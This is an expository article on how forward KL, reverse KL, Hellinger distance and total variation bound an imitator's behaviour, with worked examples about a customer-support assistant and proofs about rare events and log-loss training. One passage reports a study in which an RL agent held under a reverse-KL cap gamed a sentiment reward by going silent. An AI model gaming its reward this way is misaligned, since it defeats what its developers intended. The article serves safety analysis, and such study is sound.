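# Choosing a divergence for imitation learning guarantees: forward KL, reverse KL, Hellinger and total variation

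## Demonstrators, imitators and the four divergences

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to do a task by copying recorded examples of someone doing it, without being given an explicit goal or reward. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot arms and game-playing programs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats text generation by language models as another instance.

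Imitation learning appeals to anyone worried about what a machine might do. People have a fair idea of how a competent human behaves, so a proof that the imitator stays close to the human is also a guarantee about how the imitator behaves. Forward KL, reverse KL, Hellinger distance and total variation are the four common measures of closeness. They differ mainly in how they count two kinds of error: the imitator does something no human would do, or it fails to reproduce something humans do.

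Suppose a company has several years of chat logs in which its staff answer support requests, and it wants an assistant that answers as they did. The staff together are the *demonstrator*, and the assistant is the *imitator*. Each step has a situation (the conversation so far) and an action (the next reply). A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Probabilities are necessary because two employees would answer the same complaint differently, and so would one employee on two different days.

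A *trajectory* is one complete conversation, and the *horizon* H is the number of steps in it. If each action is a whole reply, H might be five. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) instead takes the next token as the action. A token is a word or word fragment, and a language model produces one at a time, so the same conversation then has an H in the hundreds. H has grown only because the action is defined differently, which is a reason to examine carefully any guarantee that gets worse as H grows.

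A policy, together with the customers who write in, determines a probability for every possible conversation. P denotes these probabilities when the staff answer, and Q denotes them when the assistant answers by itself, continuing from its own earlier replies. If the assistant writes something odd in its second reply, its third has to carry on from there. Given the same conversation so far, customers respond with the same probabilities in both cases.

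### The four definitions

Write τ for a trajectory, and let every sum run over all trajectories.

| Divergence | Definition | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ)/Q(τ)] | 0 to ∞, in nats |
| Reverse KL | KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(τ) log [Q(τ)/P(τ)] | 0 to ∞, in nats |
| Squared Hellinger distance | Hel²(P,Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))² | 0 to 2 |
| Total variation | TV(P,Q) = the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all events A | 0 to 1 |

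Forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how likely a conversation was under the staff with how likely it was under the assistant. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities, averaged over conversations drawn from the human logs. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a ratio of e, about 2.7. Reverse KL is the same calculation with the staff and the assistant swapped, so the average runs over conversations that the assistant produces. Total variation is the largest difference between the two in the probability of a "yes" to any yes-or-no question about the conversation. Squared Hellinger distance is the squared straight-line distance between P and Q after every probability is replaced with its square root. Taking square roots magnifies differences near zero, so a change from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 to the squared distance, while a change from 0.70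 to 0.71 adds about 0.00004.

A small calculation shows how the four divergences differ. Suppose that for one kind of refund request the staff approve 70% of the time, ask for a receipt 29% of the time and pass the customer to a supervisor 1% of the time. The first assistant never passes the customer to a supervisor and approves 71% of the time. The second uses the supervisor as often as the staff do, but it approves 69% of the time and invents a discount code 1% of the time, which no employee does.

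| | Never calls the supervisor | Invents a discount code |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ∞ | 0.0101 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0101 | ∞ |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The pattern arises because all four are f-divergences. Each applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio t = P/Q and averages the result over Q. *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) lists t log t as the function for forward KL and ½|t − 1| as the one for total variation. Squared Hellinger distance uses (√t − 1)². Reverse KL uses −log t, which *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses to connect reverse KL with a known imitation algorithm. An action that only the imitator takes has t = 0, where −log t is infinite, while the functions for forward KL, total variation and squared Hellinger equal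 0, ½ and 1. The invented discount code therefore adds nothing directly to forward KL, and the 0.0101 comes entirely from the probability the code takes away from ordinary approvals. In the supervisor case, forward and reverse KL swap roles because t is infinite.

Definitions of Hel² differ by a factor of 2. Foster and colleagues use the definition in the table, as does *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010). The proofs in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) use 1 − Σ√(P(τ)Q(τ)), which is half as large and ranges from 0 to 1. The difference matters only when comparing constants across papers. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) notes that an inequality it uses appears elsewhere with the same constants but with a Hellinger distance defined without the ½.

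### From single replies to whole conversations

Training works on single replies, but the guarantee is about whole conversations. For forward and reverse KL, an exact identity called the *chain rule* relates the divergence on single replies to the divergence on whole conversations.

The probability of a conversation is a product: one factor for each reply and one for each customer message. In the ratio P(τ)/Q(τ) the customer factors cancel, because customers follow the same rules on both sides. What remains is a product of reply-by-reply ratios, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Write p(·|s) for the staff's probabilities in situation s and q(·|s) for the assistant's. Averaging the sum over human conversations gives the version that Xu and colleagues rely on:

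KL(P‖Q) = Σₕ (average over situations s that the *human* reaches at step h) KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))

Averaging over the assistant's own conversations gives the version in Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₕ (average over situations s that the *imitator* reaches at step h) KL(q(·|s) ‖ p(·|s))

The two sums run over different situations. The conversation in which a customer tries to redeem an invented discount code has a term in the second sum but not in the first, because no employee ever ends up in that conversation. The company's logs contain only situations from the first sum.

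Small per-token divergences also add up quickly under the chain rule. An average forward KL of 0.01 nats per token gives 5 nats over 500 tokens.

Total variation and Hellinger distance can't add up like this, because both have a ceiling. Let two policies disagree completely at every step. Each step then has the maximum Hel² of 2, and the steps sum to 2H, but the whole trajectory still has a Hel² of 2. What holds instead is a pair of inequalities, which Xu and colleagues call a pseudo chain rule:

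Hel²(P,Q)/7 ≤ (average over human trajectories) Σₕ Hel²(p(·|s), q(·|s)) ≤ H · Hel²(P,Q)

*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* proves the left half, and its constant 7 replaces a factor that grew logarithmically in an earlier version. The H on the right is necessary, as the example of complete disagreement shows. For total variation, the trajectory value is at most the sum of the per-step values along human trajectories. This follows from running the human and the imitator side by side and considering the first reply on which they differ.

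There is one exact sum for Hellinger distance, of a different kind. Liu and colleagues give an identity that amounts to

Hel²(P,Q) = Σₕ Σₛ √(P(s)Q(s)) · Hel²(p(·|s), q(·|s)),

where s is the full conversation before reply h. The weight is the geometric mean of the two probabilities of getting to s. A conversation that only one of the two can reach has weight zero, and at any step the weights add up to at most 1, less and less as P and Q drift apart. A late disagreement therefore counts for little once the two have already separated. It is an elegant formula, but it isn't an average over anything the human does or anything the imitator does, so nobody can estimate it simply by sampling conversations from one side and averaging the per-step distances.

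### Converting one divergence into another

Most of the proofs in this field control one divergence and then translate the result into another. Three inequalities do nearly all of that work:

- Hel²/2 ≤ TV ≤ Hel
- Hel² ≤ KL(P‖Q), and also Hel² ≤ KL(Q‖P)
- TV ≤ √(KL/2), for KL in either direction (Pinsker's inequality)

The first relates Hellinger distance and total variation only up to a square root, which can leave a large gap. In the refund example, Hel² and TV were both about 0.01. If an employee uses each of two stock greetings half the time and an assistant uses them 60/40, Hel² is again 0.010, but TV is 0.1. A slight tilt in frequencies and a rare outright error can therefore have the same Hellinger distance but very different total variations.

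The second line follows from an inequality that Liu and colleagues use in their proof: (√x − 1)² ≤ x log x − x + 1 for every x ≥ 0. Setting x = P/Q and averaging over Q turns the left side into Hel² and the right side into forward KL. Hellinger distance is symmetric, so swapping P and Q gives the same bound for reverse KL.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for the greetings, where it bounds total variation by 0.101 and the true value is 0.1. Once KL reaches 2 nats, the inequality is uninformative, because its bound is at least 1 and total variation never exceeds 1. It is therefore uninformative for the 500-token conversation, where KL is 5 nats.

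None of these inequalities runs backwards from Hellinger or total variation to KL, and the refund table shows why. Shrink the 1% to one in a million and both Hel² and TV shrink with it, yet one of the two KLs stays infinite. A way back exists only if the ratio of P to Q has a ceiling. If P(τ)/Q(τ) ≤ V for every trajectory, then

KL(P‖Q) ≤ (2 + log V) · Hel²(P,Q).

*Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) credits this to Yang and Barron (1998). *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) applies an inequality of the same form to each step of a sequence separately. In *f-Divergence Inequalities*, Sason and Verdú (2015) prove counterparts, called reverse Pinsker inequalities, that start from total variation. *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* finds the best possible upper bound on any f-divergence,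 given the total variation and the smallest and largest values of the ratio.

If the first assistant calls the supervisor once in a million cases instead of never, the largest ratio is 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.2. Forward KL drops from infinity to 0.082 nats, and the inequality allows 0.110. The inequality is useful here, but much less so for long conversations, because the limits on the ratio multiply from step to step. Even if no token is more than twice as likely under the human as under the imitator, the ratio for a 500-token conversation can reach 2⁵⁰⁰, which makes log V 347. Liu and colleagues warn that although their guarantees have no explicit factor of H, the constant that bounds the ratio may grow with H.

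The direction of the ceiling also matters. Converting to forward KL needs a ceiling on P/Q, so the imitator must keep some probability on everything the human does. Converting to reverse KL needs a ceiling on Q/P, so the human must have some probability of doing whatever the imitator does. Liu and colleagues find the second assumption more natural when a small model learns from a large one, since the small model may concentrate on part of what the large one does. The assumption is awkward for a human demonstrator because it implies that the imitator never does anything the human would never do, which is usually what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

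### One minimizer, and when it is out of reach

Training searches through a *policy class* Π, for instance all the policies that one neural network can express with different weights. The class is *well-specified* if it contains the demonstrator's policy and *misspecified* if it doesn't. (Foster and colleagues call the first case realizability; Liu and colleagues call the two cases realizable and agnostic.)

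In a well-specified class, all four divergences have the same minimizer, Q = P, because each is zero there and positive otherwise. A learner with unlimited data and perfect optimization would therefore reach Q = P whichever divergence it minimized. However, Q is a distribution over conversations, and more than one policy may produce it. For example, two assistants that never invent a discount code can have the same Q even if they would act differently after inventing one.

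In practice, though, methods that minimize different divergences perform differently, and Ghasemipour and colleagues investigated why. Behavior cloning, which fits a policy to recorded demonstrations by supervised learning, minimizes a forward KL. AIRL, an adversarial method that also lets the imitator act and compares its behaviour with the expert's, minimizes a reverse KL. Both recover the expert at the optimum, yet the adversarial methods did far better on simulated robot tasks with few demonstrations. The direction of the KL might have explained this, or the fact that AIRL matches the situations the expert visits as well as the actions taken in them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a version of AIRL that minimizes forward KL, and they concluded that matching the situations contributed most. A comparison of two named algorithms is therefore weak evidence about their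 divergences, because the algorithms usually differ in other ways too.

The choice of divergence matters when Q differs from P, which can happen for three reasons. First, a guarantee typically bounds the divergence by a small nonzero number, and the refund table shows how much the meaning of 0.01 depends on the divergence. Second, the learner sees a finite number of conversations, and some divergences are much harder than others to reduce with the data a company has. Third, the policy class may not contain the human's policy. Suppose the only two policies available are the two assistants in the table. Minimizing forward KL then selects the one that invents discount codes, minimizing reverse KL selects the one that never calls the supervisor, and total variation is the same for both.

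## What a small value of each divergence promises

Suppose someone has proved that an imitator lies within 0.05 of its human demonstrator. The number becomes useful once we can work out from it what the imitator might do. For example, we might want to know how often it could delete a customer's account if no employee ever does, or how often it will still ask a colleague if employees sometimes do.

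Suppose the outcome of each support conversation depends on a single decision. The human settles the request (A) in 60% of conversations, asks for more details (B) in 35%, and stops to ask a colleague (C) in 5%. The human never deletes the customer's account (D).

A *leaky* imitator acts like the human in 95% of conversations and does D in the other 5%. A *narrow* imitator never does C and instead does A and B more often, in the same ratio as the human.

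| | Human | Leaky imitator | Narrow imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: settles the request | 60% | 57% | 63.2% |
| B: asks for details | 35% | 33.25% | 36.8% |
| C: asks a colleague | 5% | 4.75% | 0 |
| D: deletes the account | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Total variation from the human | | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | | 0.0506 | 0.0506 |
| Forward KL | | 0.0513 | ∞ |
| Reverse KL | | ∞ | 0.0513 |

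The two imitators have the same total variation and the same Hellinger distance from the human. The human's distribution is the leaky imitator's with D removed and the rest rescaled, and the narrow imitator's is the human's with C removed and the rest rescaled. Both removed pieces have probability 5%, and both measures are symmetric, so it doesn't matter which distribution in a pair is the human's. Someone who knows only the total variation or the Hellinger distance therefore can't tell whether the assistant occasionally deletes accounts or has stopped asking for help. Neither error is harmless. A careful employee asks a colleague when unsure, and an assistant that doesn't may well handle the hardest cases worst.

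A small forward KL limits how much probability the imitator gives to actions the human never takes, about as tightly as total variation does. The imitator's 5% on D comes out of A, B and C, just as the invented discount code took its 1% from ordinary approvals, and this loss makes the forward KL −log 0.95, the 0.0513 in the table. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) write in *f-GAIL* that forward KL ignores probability on actions the human never takes, which is right about the individual terms but misleading about the total.

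### From a divergence to a single event

An event E is anything that either happens or doesn't in a whole conversation, such as the assistant deleting the account at some point. It has probability a under the human and b under the imitator. Because P and Q are distributions over whole trajectories, E can depend on every step, and we don't have to multiply the resulting bound by H.

An observer who learns only the answer to this question has less information than one who reads the whole conversation, so P and Q can't look further apart to the first observer than to the second. This fact, called the *data-processing inequality*, holds for every f-divergence, and Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) build their results on it in *Fano's inequality for random variables*. The inequality implies that the divergence between the two-outcome distributions (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b) is at most the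 divergence between P and Q.

For KL, the chain rule gives a short proof. Reveal first whether E happened and then the rest of the conversation. KL(P‖Q) equals the KL between the two-outcome distributions plus the average KL of what remains, and the second part is never negative. For Hellinger distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the sum of √(P(τ)Q(τ)) over conversations in E is at most √(ab), and that the sum over the others is at most √((1 − a)(1 − b)). Since Hel² equals 2 minus twice the total of both sums,

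(√b − √a)² + (√(1 − b) − √(1 − a))² ≤ Hel²(P,Q).

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) argue in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* that this reduction is the best possible way to bound the probability of one event, even though it discards everything about the conversation except whether E happens. They start from a formula that obtains an f-divergence by searching over all functions of the data, and restrict the search to functions with one value on E and another off it. The best such function yields exactly the two-outcome divergence. A construction also shows that the bound can't be improved. If an imitator copies the human perfectly within the conversations where E happens and within those where it doesn't, and changes only how often E happens, the inequality becomes an equality. (If a = 0, there is nothing in E to copy, and any behaviour there will do.) The leaky and narrow imitators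 are both of this kind, so an imitator could produce the worst cases below whenever its own actions decide whether E happens.

The reduction also covers questions without a yes-or-no answer. Suppose reviewers give each conversation a harm score between 0 and 1. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the same inequalities hold when a and b are the average scores under the human and the imitator. To prove this, they draw a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and consider the event that the score reaches it. The probability of that event equals the average score, so the yes-or-no result applies.

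### The bound on b, one divergence at a time

If the total variation is at most ε, then |b − a| ≤ ε, because total variation is by definition the largest such difference.

For Hellinger distance, dropping the second square from the inequality above leaves |√b − √a| ≤ Hel. If the human never does the thing in question, then a = 0 and b ≤ Hel². Keeping the second square improves this slightly, to b ≤ Hel² − Hel⁴/4. With Hel² = 0.05, the imitator can do something the human never does in at most 4.9% of conversations. Converting Hellinger distance to total variation first, through TV ≤ Hel, gives a bound of 22%. This is more than four times looser because the total variation bound must also cover shifts in common behaviour, and a given Hellinger distance allows much larger shifts there.

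With forward KL ≤ k, the two-outcome inequality is

a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ k.

If a = 0, the first term is zero, so −log(1 − b) ≤ k, or b ≤ 1 − e^(−k). The leaky imitator reaches this limit exactly, since 1 − e^(−0.0513) = 0.05. If a > 0 and b = 0, the first term is infinite. A finite forward KL therefore means that the imitator gives some probability to everything the human does.

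Reverse KL swaps a and b:

b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ k.

With a = 0, any positive b makes the left side infinite, so b has to be 0. None of the other three divergences gives that guarantee at a nonzero value. For a > 0, Gerchinovitz and colleagues give the classical bound. The terms b log b + (1 − b) log(1 − b) never fall below −log 2, and −(1 − b) log(1 − a) is never negative. What is left is b log(1/a) − log 2 ≤ k, so

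b ≤ (k + log 2) / log(1/a).

This formula is easy to remember but gives a loose bound when k is small. If k = 0.05 and the human does the thing once in a million conversations, the bound is 5.4%, which is worse than a total variation of 0.05 would give. The bound is loose because the formula adds log 2 to k, and log 2 is about 0.69, roughly fourteen times k in this example. A second formula in the same paper, which refines Pinsker's inequality, gives an even looser bound of 6.0%.

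The exact two-outcome inequality allows only 0.64%. A calculator can solve it numerically, and there is also a formula that comes very close. In the notation here, one of the inequalities of Liu, Fan and Gündüz says that for every c > 0,

b ≤ [k + log(1 + a(eᶜ − 1))] / c.

Setting c = log(1/a), which is 13.8 here, gives the classical bound with log(2 − a) in place of log 2, and it again allows 5.4%. Setting c = 9 gives (0.05 + 0.008)/9, or 0.65%. The classical formula is close to exact when k is large. A 500-token reply can easily accumulate 5 nats, and at that value the formula allows the one-in-a-million event up to 41.2% of the time, compared with an exact maximum of 41.1%.

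### The four promises at 0.05

The table sets each divergence to at most 0.05 (Hel², in the Hellinger column) and solves the two-outcome inequality exactly.

| How often the human does it | How often the imitator might | TV | Hel² | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | at most | 5% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0 |
| Once in a million | at most | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.64% |
| 5% of the time | at least | 0 | 0.0002% | 0.81% | 0.02% |
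| Half the time | at most | 55% | 72% | 65% | 66% |

In the first two rows, only reverse KL differs from the rest. Under the other three, in about one conversation in twenty, the imitator can do something no human does, whatever it is.

In the third row, only forward KL guarantees that a noticeable part of a 5% behaviour remains, and even then more than four fifths can be lost. The entries under Hellinger distance and reverse KL are tiny rather than zero only because the limit of 0.05 is just below the values for removing the behaviour completely, which are 0.0506 for Hel² and 0.0513 nats for reverse KL. With a limit of 0.052, both entries would be zero.

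The last row shows that 0.05 means different things in different columns. When the human does something half the time, shifting its frequency by δ gives a total variation of δ, but a Hel² of only about δ² and a KL of about 2δ² in either direction. A bound of 0.05 on common behaviour is therefore much stricter for total variation than for the other three. If an assistant needs to grant and refuse refunds in roughly the human proportions, total variation is the divergence to bound.

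### Reverse KL and rare events

Reverse KL has a real advantage for anyone worried about unhuman actions, because the table shows a ceiling of zero on b when the human's probability, a, is exactly zero. When a is positive and reverse KL is held at 0.05, however, the ceiling falls very slowly as a decreases.

| Human's probability of the event | Highest probability for the imitator |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2.3% |
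| 1 in a million | 0.64% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.36% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.24% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.02% |
| 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, the event becomes a billion times rarer among humans, but the ceiling on the imitator's probability falls by a factor of less than ten. This is because the event contributes roughly b log(b/a) to the divergence, and dividing a by 1000 adds only log 1000, about 6.9, to the logarithm. The ceiling therefore falls only logarithmically as the event gets rarer, and it reaches zero only when the event has probability exactly zero among humans.

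Few events have exactly zero probability under the demonstrator. An employee might accidentally delete an account once in ten million conversations, and no company could tell from its logs that the probability wasn't zero. If the demonstrator is a language model, the usual output layer gives every token positive probability, so almost no reply is strictly impossible.

Suppose an event has probability one in a million under the expert, and we want to guarantee that its probability under the imitator is at most 1 in 10,000. Reverse KL must then be at most about 0.00036, or total variation at most about 0.0001. Reverse KL can therefore be nearly four times larger for the same guarantee, which is a useful advantage but much smaller than the infinity in the first table suggests.

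The logarithm is more worrying when the divergence is large. Setting b = 1 in the reverse-KL inequality gives log(1/a) ≤ k, so a divergence of k nats allows the imitator to always produce an event that the reference distribution produces with probability e^(−k). At ten nats, the imitator could always do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 times.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) observed something like this in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Using the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference, they trained an agent to play the teacher in a chat, with Mixtral as the student, and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They capped the total reverse KL, KL(agent‖Mixtral), at 10 or 20 nats per episode. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which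 led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts further silence once a conversation has fallen silent. With 10 nats, the agent reached this silence only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

Here a reward pushed the agent towards the unlikely behaviour. Without such pressure, an imitator would seldom reach the worst case that the inequality allows, so the tables are most relevant when a developer also trains a system on some other objective, during or after imitation. The same researchers prove that total variation is a worse constraint in that situation. An optimizer that may move at most 0.05 in total variation from a trusted policy raises the probability of only the actions that score best on its own objective, because adding a given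 amount of probability uses up the same amount of total variation whichever action receives it. If D scores best, all the added probability goes to D, even though the trusted policy never does D. Requiring a finite reverse KL would at least have kept D's probability at zero.

That protection can fail when the reverse KL is measured from a system other than the human. Suppose a developer can't compute the human's probabilities, so they keep a second system close to the leaky imitator instead. If the second system copies the leaky imitator exactly, its KL from the leaky imitator is 0, and the leaky imitator's forward KL from the human is only 0.0513. Yet the second system does D in 5% of conversations, and its reverse KL from the human is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, the first two KLs can be arbitrarily small while the third is infinite. They add that imitation training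 can usually provide only a small KL(human‖model), the direction that allows this failure. Total variation and Hellinger distance (unsquared) obey the triangle inequality, so under either one, the second system's distance from the human is at most its distance from the leaky imitator plus the leaky imitator's distance from the human.

Some measures outside the four protect far better against rare events. Chi-squared divergence is the average of (Q/P)² over human behaviour, minus 1. Liu, Fan and Gündüz list the bound b ≤ a + √(a(1 − a)χ²), so a chi-squared divergence of 0.05 limits the imitator's probability of the one-in-a-million event to 0.02%, about thirty times lower than the limit from reverse KL. A ceiling on the likelihood ratio Q/P is better still. If the imitator is never more than V times as likely as the human to produce any given conversation, summing over the conversations in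 E gives b ≤ V·a, so V = 10 turns one in a million into at most one in 100,000. Liu and colleagues assume this ceiling, which is a much stronger guarantee than a finite KL.

The *hockey-stick divergence* lies between such a ceiling and total variation. It measures the total amount by which Q exceeds γ times P, for a chosen γ ≥ 1, and the bound is b ≤ γa plus that excess. Setting γ = 1 gives the total variation bound, and setting γ = V, with no excess, gives the ceiling's bound, b ≤ Va. A developer who believes that the ratio Q/P stays below 10 except in a few conversations can set γ = 10 and account for the exceptions in the excess term.

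### Behaviour that goes missing

A finite forward KL guarantees only that the imitator's probability b is above zero for anything the human does, which is as weak as the corresponding guarantee from reverse KL. How much more it guarantees depends on the size of the bound k relative to the human's probability a. With forward KL held at 0.05, the imitator must show a behaviour at least 9.5% of the time if the human shows it 20% of the time. A 5% behaviour may fall to 0.81%, and a 1% behaviour to 1 in 40,000. If employees ask a colleague in one conversation in a thousand, the imitator may do so with a probability below 10⁻²⁵ and still satisfy the bound.

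The two-outcome inequality explains the collapse. Let r be the share of the behaviour that survives, so that b = ra. For small a the inequality is close to

a · (log(1/r) − 1 + r) ≤ k.

When a is well below k, the bracket can be large, and log(1/r) is large only if r is very small. Forward KL averages over human conversations, so a behaviour that appears in few of them has little weight, however badly the imitator does on it.

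Forward KL can improve while a model loses a rare but valuable behaviour, because a better fit to common behaviour can outweigh the loss. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) examines how well a language model does when someone draws N answers from it and keeps the best. This depends on coverage, meaning whether good answers retain enough probability to appear among the N. In a graph-reasoning task, KL fell steadily throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success in N attempts. A steadily falling KL is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its less common behaviours.

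The advantage of forward KL over the other three also depends on the size of the bound. At 0.05, it was the only one to guarantee that the imitator keeps a noticeable part of a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time. If every bound is lowered to 0.01, the imitator must still produce that behaviour at least 4% of the time under total variation, 2.5% under forward KL, 2.2% under reverse KL and 1.6% under Hellinger distance. Once the divergence is well below a behaviour's frequency, all four guarantee that the imitator keeps some of it, and total variation guarantees the most. The Hellinger bound that Foster and colleagues prove for log-loss training shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, so with enough data it also gives this guarantee for a behaviour of any given frequency, although rarer behaviours need more data.

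## Training on human samples with log loss

The company's chat logs record what each employee wrote, but not how likely the employee was to write something else. An employee who has just approved a refund can't say whether the probability of approving it was 70% or 75%. All four divergences depend on P(τ), which nobody knows for any conversation. As *The Coverage Principle* points out, this means nobody can in general estimate the forward KL between a human and a model from data. A developer can estimate it if the demonstrator is itself a language model, because the developer can read off the demonstrator's probabilities.

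Minimizing forward KL is easier than measuring it, and recorded actions are enough.

### Log loss is forward KL plus a constant

The log loss of a policy on one reply is −log q(a|s), where a is the reply the employee actually gave in situation s. For a whole conversation, the losses on the replies add up. Since log(1/q) = log(p/q) + log(1/p), averaging over human conversations gives

average log loss = KL(P‖Q) + (average over human conversations) Σₕ log [1/p(aₕ|sₕ)].

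The first term is forward KL by the chain rule. The second is the *entropy* of the staff's replies, a measure of how much their choices vary. This entropy doesn't depend on the imitator, so the policy with the lowest average log loss also has the lowest forward KL.

The staff's 70/29/1 split in the refund example has an entropy of 0.655 nats, so a perfect copy of the staff has an average log loss of 0.655. The assistant that invents discount codes has a loss of 0.665. A developer who sees only the 0.665 can't tell whether it belongs to a flawed copy of these employees or a perfect copy of slightly less predictable ones. The difference between two policies' losses is still informative, because the entropy cancels. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that for any class of policies, if the entropy is finite, a policy's excess log loss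 over the best in the class equals its excess forward KL.

Language models learn mostly in this way. In pretraining, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. Foster and colleagues show that the usual training objective is exactly behavior cloning with log loss. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example answers, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) derives the same objective from the forward KL between distributions over whole responses. It also derives a different objective, which gives earlier tokens more weight, from the forward KL between distributions over pairs of context and next token. "Minimizing forward KL" is therefore ambiguous unless the distributions are specified.

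Reverse KL can't be minimized this way. A developer can generate as many imitator conversations as they like, but calculating reverse KL requires log P(τ) for each one, which the logs don't contain.

### From log loss to a Hellinger bound

Average log loss over all possible human conversations is out of reach too, since the company has only n of them. Suppose that these n conversations are independent draws from P, and that the policy class Π is finite and contains the staff's policy. Training selects the policy with the lowest total log loss on the logs. This is maximum likelihood, because the customers' messages contribute the same factor to the probability of the logs under every policy. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy satisfies

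Hel²(P,Q) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here δ is the chance of drawing misleading logs. The underlying argument comes from earlier work by Sara van de Geer and Tong Zhang on maximum likelihood, and it takes three steps. Fix one policy in the class, with trajectory distribution Q, and let

L = Σᵢ log [Q(τᵢ)/P(τᵢ)],

summed over the n logged conversations. L is at least zero when this policy fits the logs at least as well as the staff's own policy does.

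1. **Average the square root of the likelihood ratio.** The quantity exp(L/2) is a product of n factors √(Q(τᵢ)/P(τᵢ)). Over human conversations, each factor averages Σ P(τ)√(Q(τ)/P(τ)) = Σ √(P(τ)Q(τ)), which equals 1 − Hel²/2. The conversations are independent, so the product averages (1 − Hel²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n·Hel²/2). In statistical terms, this is the *moment generating function* of half the log-likelihood ratio.
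2. **Apply Markov's inequality.** A nonnegative quantity with average m reaches 1 with probability at most m. Since L ≥ 0 means that exp(L/2) ≥ 1, this policy matches or beats the staff's own fit with probability at most exp(−n·Hel²/2).
3. **Add up the bad policies.** Call a policy bad if its Hel² exceeds ε. There are at most |Π| bad policies, so the chance that any of them matches or beats the staff's fit is at most |Π|·exp(−nε/2). This equals δ when ε = 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

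The staff's policy is in the class, so training selects a policy that fits the logs at least as well as the staff's. The selected policy is therefore not a bad one, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof uses the square root of Q/P so that one calculation can rule out both the leaky imitator's kind of error and the narrow one's. The leaky imitator deletes accounts in 5% of conversations, and the narrow one never asks a colleague, which the human does 5% of the time. Without the square root, the average of Q/P over human conversations is the probability that the imitator stays within what the human might do. That is 0.95 for the leaky imitator but 1 for the narrow one, and Markov's inequality is useless when the average is 1. Raising the ratio to a power close to zero instead gives an average of about 0.95 for the narrow imitator and about 1 for the leaky one. With the square root, the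 average is √0.95 for both.

The result is somewhat pessimistic for these two imitators. After 100 conversations, step 2 bounds each one's chance of fitting as well as the human at 7.7%. The leaky imitator's true chance is zero, because it gives every human conversation only 95% of its true probability. The narrow imitator succeeds only if no logged employee asked a colleague, which has probability 0.6%.

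Statisticians also use these steps outside imitation learning; for instance, *Polylogarithmic Sparsity of Randomly Reweighted NPMLEs for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) applies them to fitting Gaussian mixtures. The argument above needs a constant of only 2, while Foster and colleagues have 6 in a more general theorem and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) has 12.

Training doesn't have to find the exact minimum either. If the total log loss on the logged conversations is within ε nats per conversation of the best in the class, the bound in Foster and colleagues' general theorem grows by 2ε. Because ε is measured per conversation, a small gap per token can add up to a significant one in a long conversation.

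### What 10,000 conversations buy

For a class of a million policies, 10,000 logged conversations and δ = 0.01, log(|Π|/δ) = log 10⁸ ≈ 18.4, so the bound is Hel² ≤ 0.0037.

By the event bounds for Hellinger distance, an action the human never takes therefore has probability at most 0.37% under the imitator. Running the proof without the square root halves this limit to 0.18%, because the plain ratio detects unhuman actions best. For an arbitrary event, the guarantee is only that its probability shifts by at most Hel, the square root of 0.0037, or 6.1 percentage points. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) use the same limit for the average of a quality score between 0 and 1 in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

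More data tightens the two guarantees at different speeds.

| Logged conversations | Limit on an action the human never takes | Limit on the shift in any event |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 6.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.037% | 1.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037% | 0.61 points |

The middle column shrinks as 1/n and the last as 1/√n. An imitator that spends 1% of its probability on actions the human would never take loses about 0.01 nats on every human conversation. One that approves 51% of requests when the human approves 50% loses about 0.0002 nats, fifty times less, so it takes far more logs to detect. Any learner would struggle to tell so small a shift from chance variation in the logs, so the difference in rates isn't an artefact of the proof. If the human approves half of all requests, the share of approvals among 10,000 logged requests has a standard deviation of half a percentage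 point.

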